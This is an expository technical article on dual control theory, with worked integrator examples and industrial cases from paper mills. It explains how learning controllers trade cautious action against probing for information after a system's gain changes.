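# Cautious action versus information gathering for learning agents after the rules change

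## Acting and learning at the same time after a system changes

Dual control is the branch of control theory that studies how agents act on a system while still learning how it responds. The agent can be a person, an autopilot or a program that runs a chemical plant. The name goes back to Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960). A beginner faces this problem, and so does an expert when the system has changed since they learned it.

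Suppose a car runs onto ice. The car's position and speed are its state, the pressure on the brake pedal is the driver's action, and the dynamics are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state. A parameter is a number in that rule, such as the grip of the tyres, which the driver may not know. The most important parameter here is the gain, which is how far and in which direction one unit of action moves the state. Ice reduces the gain of the brake. Ruts and gusts also push the car about, and this noise means that pressing the pedal once isn't enough to determine how much grip is left. The driver therefore has to work from a belief, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, which can usually be summarised by a best estimate and a variance.

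A driver on an icy road can slow down gently and avoid sudden movements, relying only on the parts of the car's handling that the ice hasn't changed, or she can brake briefly on a straight, empty stretch. Braking takes a little time and might make the car slide, but it helps her learn how much room she will need to stop at the next junction.

### A system with one unknown

Much of the theory already shows up in a system whose state is a single number:

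y(t+1) = y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1)

Here y is the state's deviation from its target, u is the action, b is the gain, and e is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance s. The agent sees y exactly and knows s, but not b. Its loss is the sum of y² over all the steps. Engineers call this system an integrator because the state adds up the effects of all past actions and noise. Åström and Helmersson (1986) computed the dual control law for it in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*. An agent that knew b would choose u = −y/b, which cancels the whole deviation and leaves an average loss of s per step.

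Suppose the agent has learned that the gain b is 1, so it plays u = −y, and then the gain changes. Ignoring noise, if the gain shrinks to 0.2, each action removes a fifth of the deviation, which is slow but harmless. If the gain grows to 3, the first action overshoots and moves the state from y to −2y, and the deviation keeps doubling and changing sign at every step.

A change of sign is worse than most changes of size. With b = −1, the agent's correction turns y into 2y, and a stronger correction makes the state grow faster. Similarly, when a car reverses with a trailer, the trailer goes left when the wheel goes right, and a driver who responds with more of the usual steering folds the two together.

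The system's own motion can change too. If the coefficient of y(t) goes from 1 to 1.2, the deviation grows by a fifth per step with no input, so an agent can detect this change just by watching. It can detect a change in the gain only by applying an input, and Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, gives this as a reason for treating the gain as the central component of dual control.

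Finally, the safety limit can change while the dynamics stay the same, as when an inspector lowers the weight limit on a bridge. This shrinks the agent's safe set, the states it must not leave. The equation is still the same, so data on how y responds to u cannot reveal the change.

### Feldbaum's formulation

Feldbaum put the problem in statistical terms, and Medvedev (2013) restates his set-up in *О теории непараметрических систем управления*, a Russian paper on control without parametric models. A regulator receives a noisy target signal and a noisy measurement of the object's output, and sends out an action that picks up noise on the way. The disturbance acting on the object depends on an unknown quantity with a known prior distribution. A loss function compares output with target at each step, and the total risk is the expected sum of these losses. The task is to minimize the total risk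 by finding, for each step, the best rule for choosing an action based on all past actions and observations. Feldbaum allowed the rule to be random.

In this version the object has no memory, so its output depends only on the present input and disturbance. An action can therefore affect later control only by changing the information available to the regulator. In the sequel, *Dual control theory. II* (1960), Feldbaum derived the optimal algorithm in general form, first for an open-loop system, in which the regulator receives no measurement of the output, and then for a closed-loop system.

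Feldbaum wrote that control actions must, to some degree, both investigate the system and direct it. These two roles conflict. Santamaría and Ram's *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control* describes the two ways of getting the balance wrong. An agent that hurries too much takes actions that its knowledge does not justify, and one that is too cautious keeps gathering information until it can no longer do the task to the required standard.

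The same tension arises in the multi-armed bandit, the textbook problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* lists three ways in which dual control differs: an action can alter the agent's later opportunities to learn, measurements are often incomplete, and the real system may contain dynamics that the model leaves out. As an example of the first difference, trying a bad slot machine leaves the other machines unchanged, but a driver who tests the brake on a bend may end up in a ditch, with little chance to learn more about braking.

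### How one action changes the belief

Before it acts, the agent holds a belief about b in the form of a normal distribution with estimate m and variance p. It chooses u and predicts that the state will land at y + m u. The state lands somewhere else. The miss has two possible sources: noise, with variance s, and the error in m, which contributes u² p. Bayes' rule divides the miss between them, and writing m′ and p′ for the new estimate and variance, the result is

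m′ = m + [u p / (s + u² p)] × miss

p′ = p s / (s + u² p)

as Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, sets out for exactly this system. To see the formulas at work, let m, p and s all equal 1, let the state stand at 5, and let the agent choose u = −2. It predicts 3. The state lands at 4.2, a miss of 1.2. The bracket equals −0.4, so the estimate drops from 1 to 0.52, and the variance drops from 1 to 0.2. The push moved the state less than the agent expected, and the agent now thinks the gain is weaker.

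With u = 0 the second formula gives p′ = p. An idle agent learns nothing about the gain, however long it watches, because b has dropped out of the equation of motion. Small actions are hardly better. With p and s at 1, an action of size 0.1 leaves the variance at 0.99, while an action of size 1 halves it. The formula is easier to read upside down:

1/p′ = 1/p + u²/s

The precision of the estimate is the inverse of its variance, and each action u adds u²/s to that precision. Doubling the size of an action therefore quadruples the precision gained, whatever the action's direction.

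The new variance also does not depend on where the state lands, so the agent can calculate in advance how much an action will reduce its uncertainty. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) write the update so that it shows this reduction in variance equals the variance of the change in the estimate. In the example, the variance falls by 0.8, so before acting, the agent can expect its estimate to shift by a random amount with variance 0.8, though it cannot know in which direction.

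All of this assumes that b is constant, so the variance can never rise. This is a problem if the system changes without the agent noticing. Suppose long practice has reduced p to 0.01 around an estimate of 1, with s = 1, and the gain then flips to −1. The agent would need about a hundred actions of size one just to bring its estimate down to zero. Åström (1987) describes the usual fix in *Adaptive Control*, which is to let the parameter drift in the model by adding a random step to it each time. This increases p at every step, so the estimate stays open to correction.

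### Why the exact solution is rarely computable

Suppose the agent has T steps left and aims to minimize the expected sum of y² over them. Its choice at each step can depend on all its past observations and actions. This history grows by two numbers per step, and a complete plan must specify an action for every possible history of every length, which is infeasible in this form.

For the integrator, the belief about b stays normal after every update, so m and p contain all the information in the history about b. Åström calls the triple (y, m, p) the hyperstate. The probabilities for the next hyperstate depend only on the present one and the action, so an agent can forget its history and plan as if the hyperstate were an ordinary, fully observed state. Its plan then takes into account how each action affects its knowledge of b as well as y.

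Planning then runs backwards from the end, the method Richard Bellman named dynamic programming. Let V be the smallest expected loss from a given triple onwards. It satisfies

V(y, m, p) at step t = the minimum over u of the expected value of [ y′² + V(y′, m′, p′) at step t+1 ]

At the last step, the agent has no future steps to consider, and the minimum is s + p y²/(m² + p). One step earlier, the agent has to average that fraction over all possible next states. The action u changes y′, m′ and p′ together, the average has no closed form, and the agent still has to search for the best u. Each earlier step repeats this work using an approximation of the step after it.

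A computer can solve the problem numerically when only one gain is unknown. Åström reduces the three variables to two by rescaling them by the noise and the uncertainty, then tabulates the result on a grid of 128 by 128 points. The grid quickly becomes too large as unknowns are added. A system with three state variables and six unknown parameters needs six estimates and 21 variances and covariances, which makes 30 numbers even if the agent sees the state exactly. A grid with ten values for each would have 10³⁰ points. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, report that an approximate method solved a 20-period problem of that size in about 45 seconds on a mainframe of the time, so the difficulty comes more from requiring an exact solution than from the size of the problem.

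Dynamic programming runs into trouble well before 30 dimensions. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) compares it with another method and finds similar costs for problems with one or two dimensions. At three, the grid is already so coarse that dynamic programming has a cost of 43.0, against 35.3 for the other method. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson study a problem simpler than the integrator, a static system with no moving state, and the recursion still has no closed form in general. The theory of the version with several parameters is also unfinished. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) prove that standard algorithms converge on the optimal solution of a surrogate problem, in which a random variable with countably many values replaces the normal one. They leave open how far the surrogate's answers are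 from the original's. Wittenmark (1995) had already noted in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* that the optimal solution is generally straightforward to characterise but numerically demanding to find.

### The dual effect

An action has a dual effect if it influences future uncertainty as well as the state. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) formally requires that the action have a nonzero probability of changing the variance or a higher central moment of a hidden quantity, or its entropy if the quantity is discrete. The integrator meets this condition because p′ depends on u.

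In some systems, probing has no benefit because the agent's actions don't affect how accurately it can estimate the state. A driver who knows her car perfectly but sees the road through a dirty windscreen, for example, can't see any better by steering differently. The same is true when the dynamics are linear, the loss is quadratic, the noise is normal and the agent knows all the parameters. The best the agent can do then is treat its estimate of the state as the truth.

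A dual effect makes information available, but its value depends on the decisions still to come, so probing is not always worthwhile. On the last step of a task, an action may teach the agent a great deal that it will never use. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson point out more generally that, for a single step of the recursion, acting on the estimate alone can remain the best choice even when the action changes the variance, as long as the expected future loss does not depend on that action.

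### Controllers by what they take into account

A certainty-equivalent controller acts as if its current estimate were true. In the integrator, it sets u = −y/m, where y is the state and m is the estimate. With y = 5 and m = 0.5, it chooses u = −10 whether the estimate's variance is 0.01 or 100. Engineers often build adaptive controllers this way, re-estimating the parameters at each step and then designing the control law as if the estimates were correct. Ritschel (2026) writes in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* that certainty equivalence does not guarantee the best result in adaptive control and that people assume it for convenience.

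A cautious controller also uses the variance, to allow for the chance that its estimate is wrong. In the integrator, it takes smaller actions as the variance p grows, using a formula derived from the last step of the dynamic program. It does not consider what it will learn from its action.

Both controllers can learn passively, by updating m and p after every step with whatever the data happen to show. Ritschel, like Bar-Shalom and Tse before him, calls the result accidental. The certainty-equivalent agent that chose −10 cuts the variance from 1 to about 0.01 in one move, although it did not choose that move to gain information. In one example in *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control*, however, an agent that did not seek information would neither act nor learn over the entire time horizon, while the actively learning controller settled on the true parameter within about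 one unit of time.

A dual controller chooses an action by weighing both its effect on the system and the information it will produce. Like other controllers, it cannot observe future measurements, but it takes their statistics into account. Bar-Shalom and Tse use this to distinguish a feedback controller, which uses only the measurements it already has, from a closed-loop controller, which also anticipates later measurements and can estimate the value of what they are likely to reveal. Choosing an action partly for that information is called probing, or active learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) makes the same distinction between adaptive and dual control, and notes that machine learning researchers know dual control as Bayesian reinforcement learning.

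In his 1987 paper, Åström simulated a dual controller on an integrator whose gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through the run. The controller handled this with little difficulty. It started probing well before the sign changed, and it switched between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero.

The designer of a robust controller fixes a set of possible dynamics in advance and looks for one rule that performs tolerably on the worst of them. For example, the rule u = −k y turns y into (1 − b k) y. If b lies anywhere between 0.5 and 2, then k = 0.8 removes at least 40 per cent of the deviation at every step, and the agent never has to learn b. The rule fails if b may be either 1 or −1, because the multiplier is 1 − k in one case and 1 + k in the other, so any nonzero k makes the deviation grow without bound in one of them. Åström uses this case, an integrator with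 unknown sign, as his standard example of what constant feedback cannot handle.

Some methods avoid this problem without using any belief about b. Åström describes Roger Nussbaum's nonlinear rule, in which the feedback grows and alternates in sign until the state settles. In simulation it recovered after starting with the wrong sign, but the initial conditions were carefully chosen, and Åström warns that its actions can be quite violent. Rantzer's 2026 controller guards against the worst case over a fixed set of gains, including gains of opposite sign, and still gathers data. In a simulated run it did nothing for three steps, because exploring was not yet worthwhile, then randomised its action for one step and quickly learned the gain.

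Researchers often compare such different agents by their regret, which is an agent's total loss minus the loss of an agent that knew the true dynamics from the start. In the integrator, the informed agent loses about s per step, so regret is the total loss above s per step, including losses from deliberate tests and from mistakes that a test would have prevented.

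## Caution, and how a cautious controller can stop learning

The cautious controller minimises the expected squared deviation after a single step. In the integrator, this has three parts:

expected y′² = (y + m u)² + p u² + s

The first part is the deviation that would remain if the estimate m were exactly right. The second is the cost of being unsure about the gain, and it grows with the square of the action. The third is noise, which no action can reduce. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious action:

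u = −m y / (m² + p)

In a thesis on pulp and paper mills, Ismail (2001) derives this rule for the same system alongside the certainty-equivalent rule u = −y/m. The cautious action is the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by m²/(m² + p).

Let y, m and p all equal 1. The certainty-equivalent agent plays −1 and expects to cancel the whole deviation, but uncertainty about the gain gives it an expected loss of 1 above the noise. The cautious agent plays −0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.5, with 0.25 from the uncorrected deviation and 0.25 from the uncertainty. Doing nothing would also give an expected loss of 1, so here the full correction is no better on average than no correction. The full correction is worse than doing nothing when p exceeds m², which means the standard deviation of the gain estimate is larger than the estimate itself. The cautious action always has a lower expected loss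 than doing nothing, unless m or y is zero.

Caution makes little difference when the agent knows the gain fairly well. A standard deviation of 10 per cent of the estimate reduces the action by only 1 per cent, and one of 50 per cent reduces it by 20 per cent. A standard deviation three times the estimate reduces it by 90 per cent.

### Brainard's argument in economic policy

Economists know this result from Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). Before then, the standard advice was certainty equivalence, which Simon and Theil had introduced in the 1950s. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* explains that certainty equivalence allows a policymaker to ignore uncertainty about the disturbances that will hit the economy. Brainard considered a policymaker who is also unsure how strongly the economy will respond to policy.

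Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by 2 per cent, and one unit of stimulus raises output by 1 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the bank ignored the uncertainty, it would apply 2 units. Brainard's formula, which is the cautious rule with the gap in output in place of the deviation, gives 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 units. Alan Blinder, commenting as a central banker, summarized the advice as to work out the right policy without the uncertainty "and then do less", a phrase that *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes. Doing less means making a smaller total response, which is different from reaching the full 2 units gradually.

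The argument needs several premises, and the conclusion can fail if any of them does.

The effect of policy must be linear, meaning that doubling the action doubles both the expected effect and the possible error. A sticking valve does not meet this condition, because a small push may do nothing while a larger one moves it reliably.

The argument for acting less strongly under uncertainty requires a quadratic loss, which makes overshooting as bad as undershooting by the same amount. When the losses are unequal, uncertainty can call for a stronger action. For example, a driver heading for a cliff edge loses almost nothing by stopping early, so she should press harder if she is unsure of her brakes.

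*Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* notes that the policymaker must also know the probability distribution of the uncertain parameters. Without that distribution, a central bank can't use the formula to calculate how much to scale back its response.

The encyclopedia article *Multiplier uncertainty* states a further assumption in its derivation, which is that the strength of policy is uncorrelated with the other shocks. A correlation can cancel the case for caution or even reverse it. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, gives the cautious rule for a system whose own motion is uncertain too. In this report's notation, if the system multiplies y by an unknown a at each step, with estimate 1, and c is the covariance between a and b, the rule is

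u = −(m + c) y / (m² + p)

With m, p and c equal to 1, the action is −y, the same as under certainty equivalence. If a and b are also equally uncertain, their errors are always equal, so they cancel exactly. If a is twice as uncertain as b and their errors are still perfectly correlated, c is 2 and the best one-step action is −1.5y, which is 50% larger than the certainty-equivalent action.

Finally, Brainard's policymaker decides only once. When policy is set repeatedly, uncertainty about how long deviations persist can favour a stronger response, because a large deviation today makes tomorrow's harder to predict. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* finds, in a model of the Australian economy where the central bank does not learn, that allowing for uncertain parameters can call for more active policy. An agent that acts repeatedly can also use new information to improve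 its later decisions, but caution reduces how much information it gets.

### Turn-off

The problem is worst when the estimated gain is close to zero. The table compares the two rules when y, p and s all equal 1. Cost is the expected squared deviation above the noise, and variance is the agent's uncertainty about the gain after seeing the result.

| Estimate m | Cautious action | Cost | New variance | Certainty-equivalent action | Cost | New variance |
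|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.86 | −2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | −0.099 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | −100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

As the estimated gain falls, the certainty-equivalent agent takes larger and larger actions. It learns the gain almost perfectly but incurs an enormous loss. The cautious agent does less and less. At an estimate of 0.1, it exerts almost no control, its loss is almost as large as an idle agent's, and it removes only 1 per cent of its uncertainty.

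Åström reports that the cautious controller's signal can stay at zero for long periods, which is called turn-off. He traces the observation to earlier work with Björn Wittenmark, who also wrote a report about it, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

If the gain also drifts, uncertainty can grow while the controller runs. Suppose the drift adds 0.02 to the variance at each step. In the third row of the table, the action lowers the variance from 1 to 0.99, and the drift then raises it to 1.01. The next action is slightly smaller for the same deviation and estimate, and Ismail calls this a vicious circle. To keep the variance at 1, the agent would need actions of about 0.14. With an estimate of 0.1, the cautious rule produces actions that large only when the state is at least 1.44 from its target.

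Turn-off does sometimes end, but by accident. When the estimate is close to zero, the cautious action is roughly −m y/p, and putting this into the formula for updating the belief gives

new estimate ≈ m × (1 − y × miss / s)

Each step therefore multiplies the old estimate by some factor. While y is small, that factor is close to 1, so a tiny estimate stays tiny. But an agent that has stopped acting no longer corrects the state, and noise gradually carries the state away from its target. With s = 1, an uncontrolled integrator takes about a hundred steps on average to wander ten units from its target. At that distance, an ordinary miss of size 1 multiplies the estimate by −9 or 11, and a few such steps make it large enough for the agent to act again.

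The miss is almost entirely noise at this stage, so the revived estimate may well have the wrong sign. The agent finds out only because its actions have become large enough to be informative. Hughes and Jacobs discussed these episodes in *Turn-off, Escape and Probing in Non-linear Stochastic Control* (1974). A sudden disturbance or a new target can also prompt large actions by creating a large deviation to correct. Escape is harder in a system that settles by itself, since the state may never go far enough from its target to prompt a large action.

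The standard advice about cautious control depends on whether the gain changes over time. Ritschel recommends it for parameters that are constant or nearly so and considers it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. An agent estimating a constant gain keeps all the precision it acquires, so the information from even small actions accumulates. When the gain drifts, old evidence loses its value and the agent needs a steady supply of new evidence, which the cautious rule does nothing to secure. Ismail goes further and considers turn-off a reason never to use the cautious controller in practice.

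The alternative is a dual controller. Jacobs and Patchell (*Caution and probing in stochastic control*, 1972) concluded from two simple solved problems that a control law may need separate terms for caution and probing. Heirung, Ydstie and Foss (*Dual MPC for FIR Systems*) find both in the cost function of a controller that plans several steps ahead, where present uncertainty is a reason for caution and the uncertainty that will remain after later actions is a reason to probe. Cervin (*Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, 1998) computed an approximate dual controller for an integrator whose gain varies over time, and it performed much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers.

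### When the gain has changed sign

After a change, a cautious action can slow the growth of the deviation while still pushing in the wrong direction. Suppose the gain has flipped from 1 to −1 while the agent's estimate is still 1. The certainty-equivalent action, −y, doubles the deviation. If p is 1, the cautious action is half as large and multiplies the deviation by 1.5. Without any updating, five steps would multiply the deviation by 32 with the certainty-equivalent action and by 7.6 with the cautious one.

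Doing nothing would be better, but only because an integrator stays where it is without input. If the deviation grew by 20 per cent per step on its own, an idle agent would lose control too. An agent that had the sign right but acted too weakly would also lose control. With a true gain of 1, an action of −0.1y would still let the deviation grow by 10 per cent per step.

Updating the belief helps, but it can also lead the cautious agent into turn-off. In this example, y, p and s start at 1, the gain is −1 throughout, and noise is left out to make the pattern easier to see.

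| Step | State before acting | Estimate | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.78 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 0.01 | −0.08 |

The agent quickly learns that its estimate was too high. But the estimate has to pass through zero to get from 1 to −1, and the cautious action shrinks to zero there. After four steps the agent has almost stopped acting and learning. About half of its original variance remains, and the deviation is nearly three times as large as at the start.

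The certainty-equivalent agent escapes this situation by making a very large error. Suppose a little noise on the first step brings the state to 1.9 rather than 2. The agent's estimate falls to 0.05, so it plays −38, and the state jumps to 39.9. That error moves the estimate to about −0.999, and the next action brings the state almost exactly back to its target. The jump adds about 1,600 in squared deviation, which the stalled cautious agent would take roughly a hundred steps to accumulate. Whether the jump is acceptable depends on whether the system can survive a deviation of 40.

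### Wood-chip refiners

This is a practical problem in paper mills. A chip refiner grinds wood chips into pulp between two grooved plates, at least one of which rotates. The fibres and steam between the plates form a pad a few hundred micrometres thick that loads the motor. The controller adjusts the gap between the plates to hold the load at a chosen level, because the energy used per tonne of wood largely determines the quality of the pulp.

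Normally, closing the gap squeezes the pad and raises the load. Past a certain point the pad collapses, and closing the gap further lowers the load, so the gain has changed sign. If the load then falls below its target, the controller closes the plates more, which lowers the load again, and this repeats until the plates collide and are damaged. The runaway is the same as in the flipped integrator example above. According to Allison (1994), in *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load*, a collapse can start with a change in the operating point or with a disturbance in the feed rate or pulp consistency. The gain also drifts slowly as the plates wear.

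Simple safeguards don't work very well. A fixed lower limit on the gap fails because the collapse point moves unpredictably, and Ismail warns that such a limit can also make the plates swing between the open position and the limit. Returning to the gap at which the pad collapsed doesn't restore the pad, which rebuilds only after the plates open further. Adjustments also take time to have an effect. On one refiner, the load took about four seconds to begin responding.

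*Self-tuning control of a chip refiner motor load* (1982) describes Guy Dumont's trial of a passively learning controller on an industrial refiner. The controller re-estimated the gain from operating data, gradually discounting older data, and followed rules for pulling the plates apart after a collapse. It had some success, but Ismail reports that engineers judged it too unreliable to run continuously without supervision. The main difficulty was choosing how quickly to discount older data, because the same rate had to suit both slow wear and sudden collapse.

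Dumont and Åström's *Wood Chip Refiner Control* (1988) then compared passive learning with active and dual controllers in simulation. They replaced the usual quadratic loss with two others designed for the refiner's peculiarities, and these performed better. However, the simulated refiners were simple, with no delay between an action and its effect. Nobody had used the scheme on a real refiner by the time of Allison, Ciarniello and colleagues' 1996 patent, *Automatic refiner load control*.

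Allison (1995), a paper with the same title as the thesis, reported the industrial trials. Allison and colleagues combined an estimator that tracked several models at once, a controller that deliberately probed, and simple rules for dealing with collapse, and tested several combinations on a working refiner. Probing helped significantly in identifying changes in the gain and helped to prevent turn-off, and they concluded that the dual controller seemed worth the extra effort of building it. They were less convinced by their elaborate estimator, and thought a more conventional one might have been enough.

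Two of their other findings had little to do with probing. Pulling the plates back by a variable distance worked better than pulling them back by a fixed one. Recording the maximum load at the first collapse and keeping the target below it afterwards could also improve control. A controller can't reach a target above the maximum, so it will keep closing the plates until the pad collapses. The patent automates a similar correction. Its preferred version adds up the evidence of a reversed gain over the past 60 seconds and, if the total crosses a threshold, lowers the target to the highest load measured in that period.

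The trials support probing as part of a larger design, but they don't establish that a refiner needs all of that design. Ismail describes a later, much simpler scheme by Owen and colleagues that added a small test signal to the actions of an ordinary controller with fixed settings. When a regression on the data showed that the sign had probably changed, the scheme switched the controller off and pulled the plates back by a preset distance.

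Ismail tested a dual controller on a paper coater, a machine that spreads coating onto paper with a flexible blade. The coater's gain drifts and often changes sign. Mills usually switched off automatic control when it became unstable, so the standard controller was rarely on for more than half of a blade's life. The dual controller's loss included future uncertainty about the gain, so probing could lower the loss. In the first trial it cut the variation in coating weight across the sheet by about 50 per cent. In the second it did about as well as the standard controller, and in a later one it did better. It also kept control for the blade's entire life, including periods when operators would normally have had to switch off automatic control.

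## Probing: what information is worth and what it costs

The value of a probe is the expected reduction in later losses from a better belief, minus any loss the probe adds now.

Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, solve a case small enough to show the whole calculation. An agent acts twice on a system with an unknown gain b. Apart from a part it can't influence, its loss at each step is the squared difference between its action u and −b. After the first action it observes b u plus noise with variance 1. On the second step it has no reason to learn any more, so it acts on its estimate and expects to lose the variance that remains. With estimate m and variance p at the start, the best first action minimises

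(u + m)² + p / (1 + p u²)

The first part is the price of moving away from the action that looks best, and the second is the remaining variance.

Suppose m is 0 and p is 4. If the agent plays 0, it learns nothing and the total loss is 4. If it plays 0.87 or −0.87, it loses 0.75 immediately but cuts the variance to 1, for a total loss of 1.75. The information is worth 3, so the probe's net value is 2.25.

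Increasing u² by a small amount δ directly adds δ to the loss and lowers the remaining variance by δ times the square of that variance. More probing therefore stops helping once the variance falls to 1. If the estimate is 0 and the variance starts at 1 or less, the agent shouldn't probe at all.

That threshold depends on how often the agent will use what it learns. If a single measurement informs N later decisions instead of one, the remaining variance adds N times as much loss, and probing is worthwhile until the variance falls to 1/√N. With a hundred later decisions, the agent should reduce the variance to 0.1, which takes an action of about 3.1 if the variance starts at 4.

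Ordinary actions often provide the information an agent would otherwise probe for. With an estimate of 5 and a variance of 4, the action that looks best before considering the value of information is −5, which cuts the variance to 0.04. Including that value changes the best action only to −5.01, so the agent has almost no reason to probe deliberately.

Information can also be worthless while the agent is quite uncertain. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson give the example of a later cost that is zero while the variance is below some threshold and rises once the variance exceeds it. Below the threshold, learning more doesn't reduce the cost. Similarly, a driver who always leaves fifty metres doesn't need to know whether her stopping distance is twenty metres or twenty-five.

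They also describe cost functions for which information has a negative value. A measurement lowers the variance p but also moves the estimate m by a random amount. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson prove that these effects cancel in the expected value of m² + p, which stays the same whatever the agent does. If the later cost is m² + λp, information is therefore useful when λ is above 1, neutral at 1 and harmful below 1. The harmful case can't arise from the true cost of the best later plan, because an agent can always ignore a measurement. It can arise when a designer replaces the true cost with an approximation, and the agent will then avoid informative actions for no good reason.

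### Caution and probing in the same sum

Bar-Shalom and Tse approximate the expected cost of an action as the sum of three terms. The deterministic term is what the cost would be if the estimates were exactly right. The caution term covers present uncertainty and future noise, which the action can't remove, though it can change how much they add to the cost. The probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes later decisions, weighted by how much it will matter then.

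When only the gain is unknown, a larger action moves the last two terms in opposite directions, because it makes the next state more uncertain but leaves less uncertainty about the gain. With p and s equal to 1, doubling the action from 1 to 2 raises the variance of the next state from 1 to 4 and lowers the remaining variance of the gain from 0.5 to 0.2. Which change matters more depends on the weights, and the weight on remaining uncertainty is roughly the value of information.

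Bar-Shalom and Tse tried this on a two-period problem with the dynamics

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + c + e(t+1)

The agent knows a and c but not the gain b. The state starts at its target, and the constant c pushes it away. The cost is the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared actions over both periods. The true optimum was found by trying many first actions, with 10,000 simulations for each. Each simulation drew a gain from the agent's prior belief, updated the belief after the first period and then chose the best second action.

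They compared the optimum with five approximate methods: certainty equivalence, a cautious method that plans both periods but ignores future learning, two learning methods by the economists MacRae and Chow, and their own three-term method. The table gives five of their seven cases.

| Case | Setting | Certainty-equivalent action | Cautious action | Best action | Certainty-equivalent cost | Cautious cost | Best cost |
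|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Estimated gain −0.5 | 2.53 | 1.71 | 1.63 | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.23 |
| II | As I, but action is cheaper | 5.30 | 2.69 | 2.46 | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.50 |
| III | As II, with five times the noise variance | 5.30 | 2.69 | 2.85 | 18.47 | 14.55 | 14.54 |
| IV | As II, but estimated gain 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 17.60 |
| VII | Weaker push, and the first deviation costs nothing | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

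In Case I, the cautious method is almost optimal even though it doesn't take learning into account, because any sensible action is large enough to reveal a good deal about the gain. An action of 2.53 minimizes the deterministic term, but the caution term rises steeply with the action, so the best action is about a third smaller.

Case IV is different because the agent has no idea which way its action will move the state. Four of the five approximate methods do nothing, at a cost of 24.10. The best first action, 1.67, lowers the cost to 17.60. An action of −1.67 would do equally well because the gain is equally likely to be positive or negative. This probe adds about 1 to the expected cost of the first period and takes about 7.5 off the second. The fifth method, Bar-Shalom and Tse's own, also probes. Its first action of 2.40 is too large but still lowers the cost to 18.70.

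Cases II and III differ only in the noise. With little noise, the best action is slightly smaller than the cautious one, perhaps because the agent expects to correct the state more accurately in the second period and so needs to correct it less now. With more noise, the agent learns less from an action of the same size, and the best action is larger than the cautious one. An agent that takes future learning into account may therefore act either less or more strongly than a cautious one.

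Bar-Shalom and Tse write that caution dominates probing in every case except Case IV. Their figures for Case VII don't fit this, since the best action in that case is two and a half times the certainty-equivalent action. The cost function ignores the deviation after the first period, so the agent can disturb the state at that point and be penalized only for the effort.

They warn that with two periods, only one later decision can benefit from a probe, which favours methods that don't plan to learn. They also warn that no method was best throughout. Their own method had a higher cost than the cautious method in every case except IV, and most of the differences were small. They called for tests over longer horizons.

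In *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, Tse (1974) simulated a system with three state variables and six unknown parameters over 20 steps. In one task, the controller had to bring a single state variable to a set value by the end. Over 20 runs, the average cost was 114 for a certainty-equivalent controller, 14 for a dual controller and 6 for a controller that knew the parameters. The highest cost in any run was 458 under certainty equivalence and 53 under dual control.

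In a harder task, where all three state variables had to reach set values, the dual controller used much more effort near the start, when the information would help most. Its average cost was 28, against 15 with known parameters. The certainty-equivalent controller averaged 104, slightly lower than on the easier task. Tse attributes this to the harder task forcing it to act strongly in the last few steps, so that it learned more by accident. Costs varied so much between runs that the gap of 10 between the tasks means little by itself, but the estimation errors Tse recorded do show that the controller learned the gains better in the harder task.

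### Where the best action exceeds the cautious one

The integrator from the earlier sections allows a cleaner comparison because the agent is penalized only for deviations, not effort. Åström and Helmersson's *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* introduced a representation that makes the dual, cautious and certainty-equivalent rules easy to compare. According to Heirung and colleagues, their numerical solution took 180 hours of computing for a horizon of 30 steps.

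On the last step the dual and cautious rules are identical, because the agent will never use what it learns. They first differ with two steps left, a case simple enough to calculate directly from the same recursion. Let the state be 3, and let the gain variance and the noise variance both be 1.

| Estimated gain | Cautious action | Best action with two steps left | Certainty-equivalent action |
|---|---|---|---|
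| 0 | 0 | 1.2 in either direction | undefined |
| 1 | −1.5 | −1.76 | −3 |
| 10 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

How much the three rules differ depends on the size of the estimated gain relative to its standard deviation, which is 1 here. When the estimate is ten standard deviations from zero, the agent knows the gain well enough that all three rules agree. At one standard deviation, the best action is about a sixth larger than the cautious one but far smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. At zero, the cautious agent stops acting, which is the turn-off problem described earlier, while the best action is a substantial push in an arbitrary direction.

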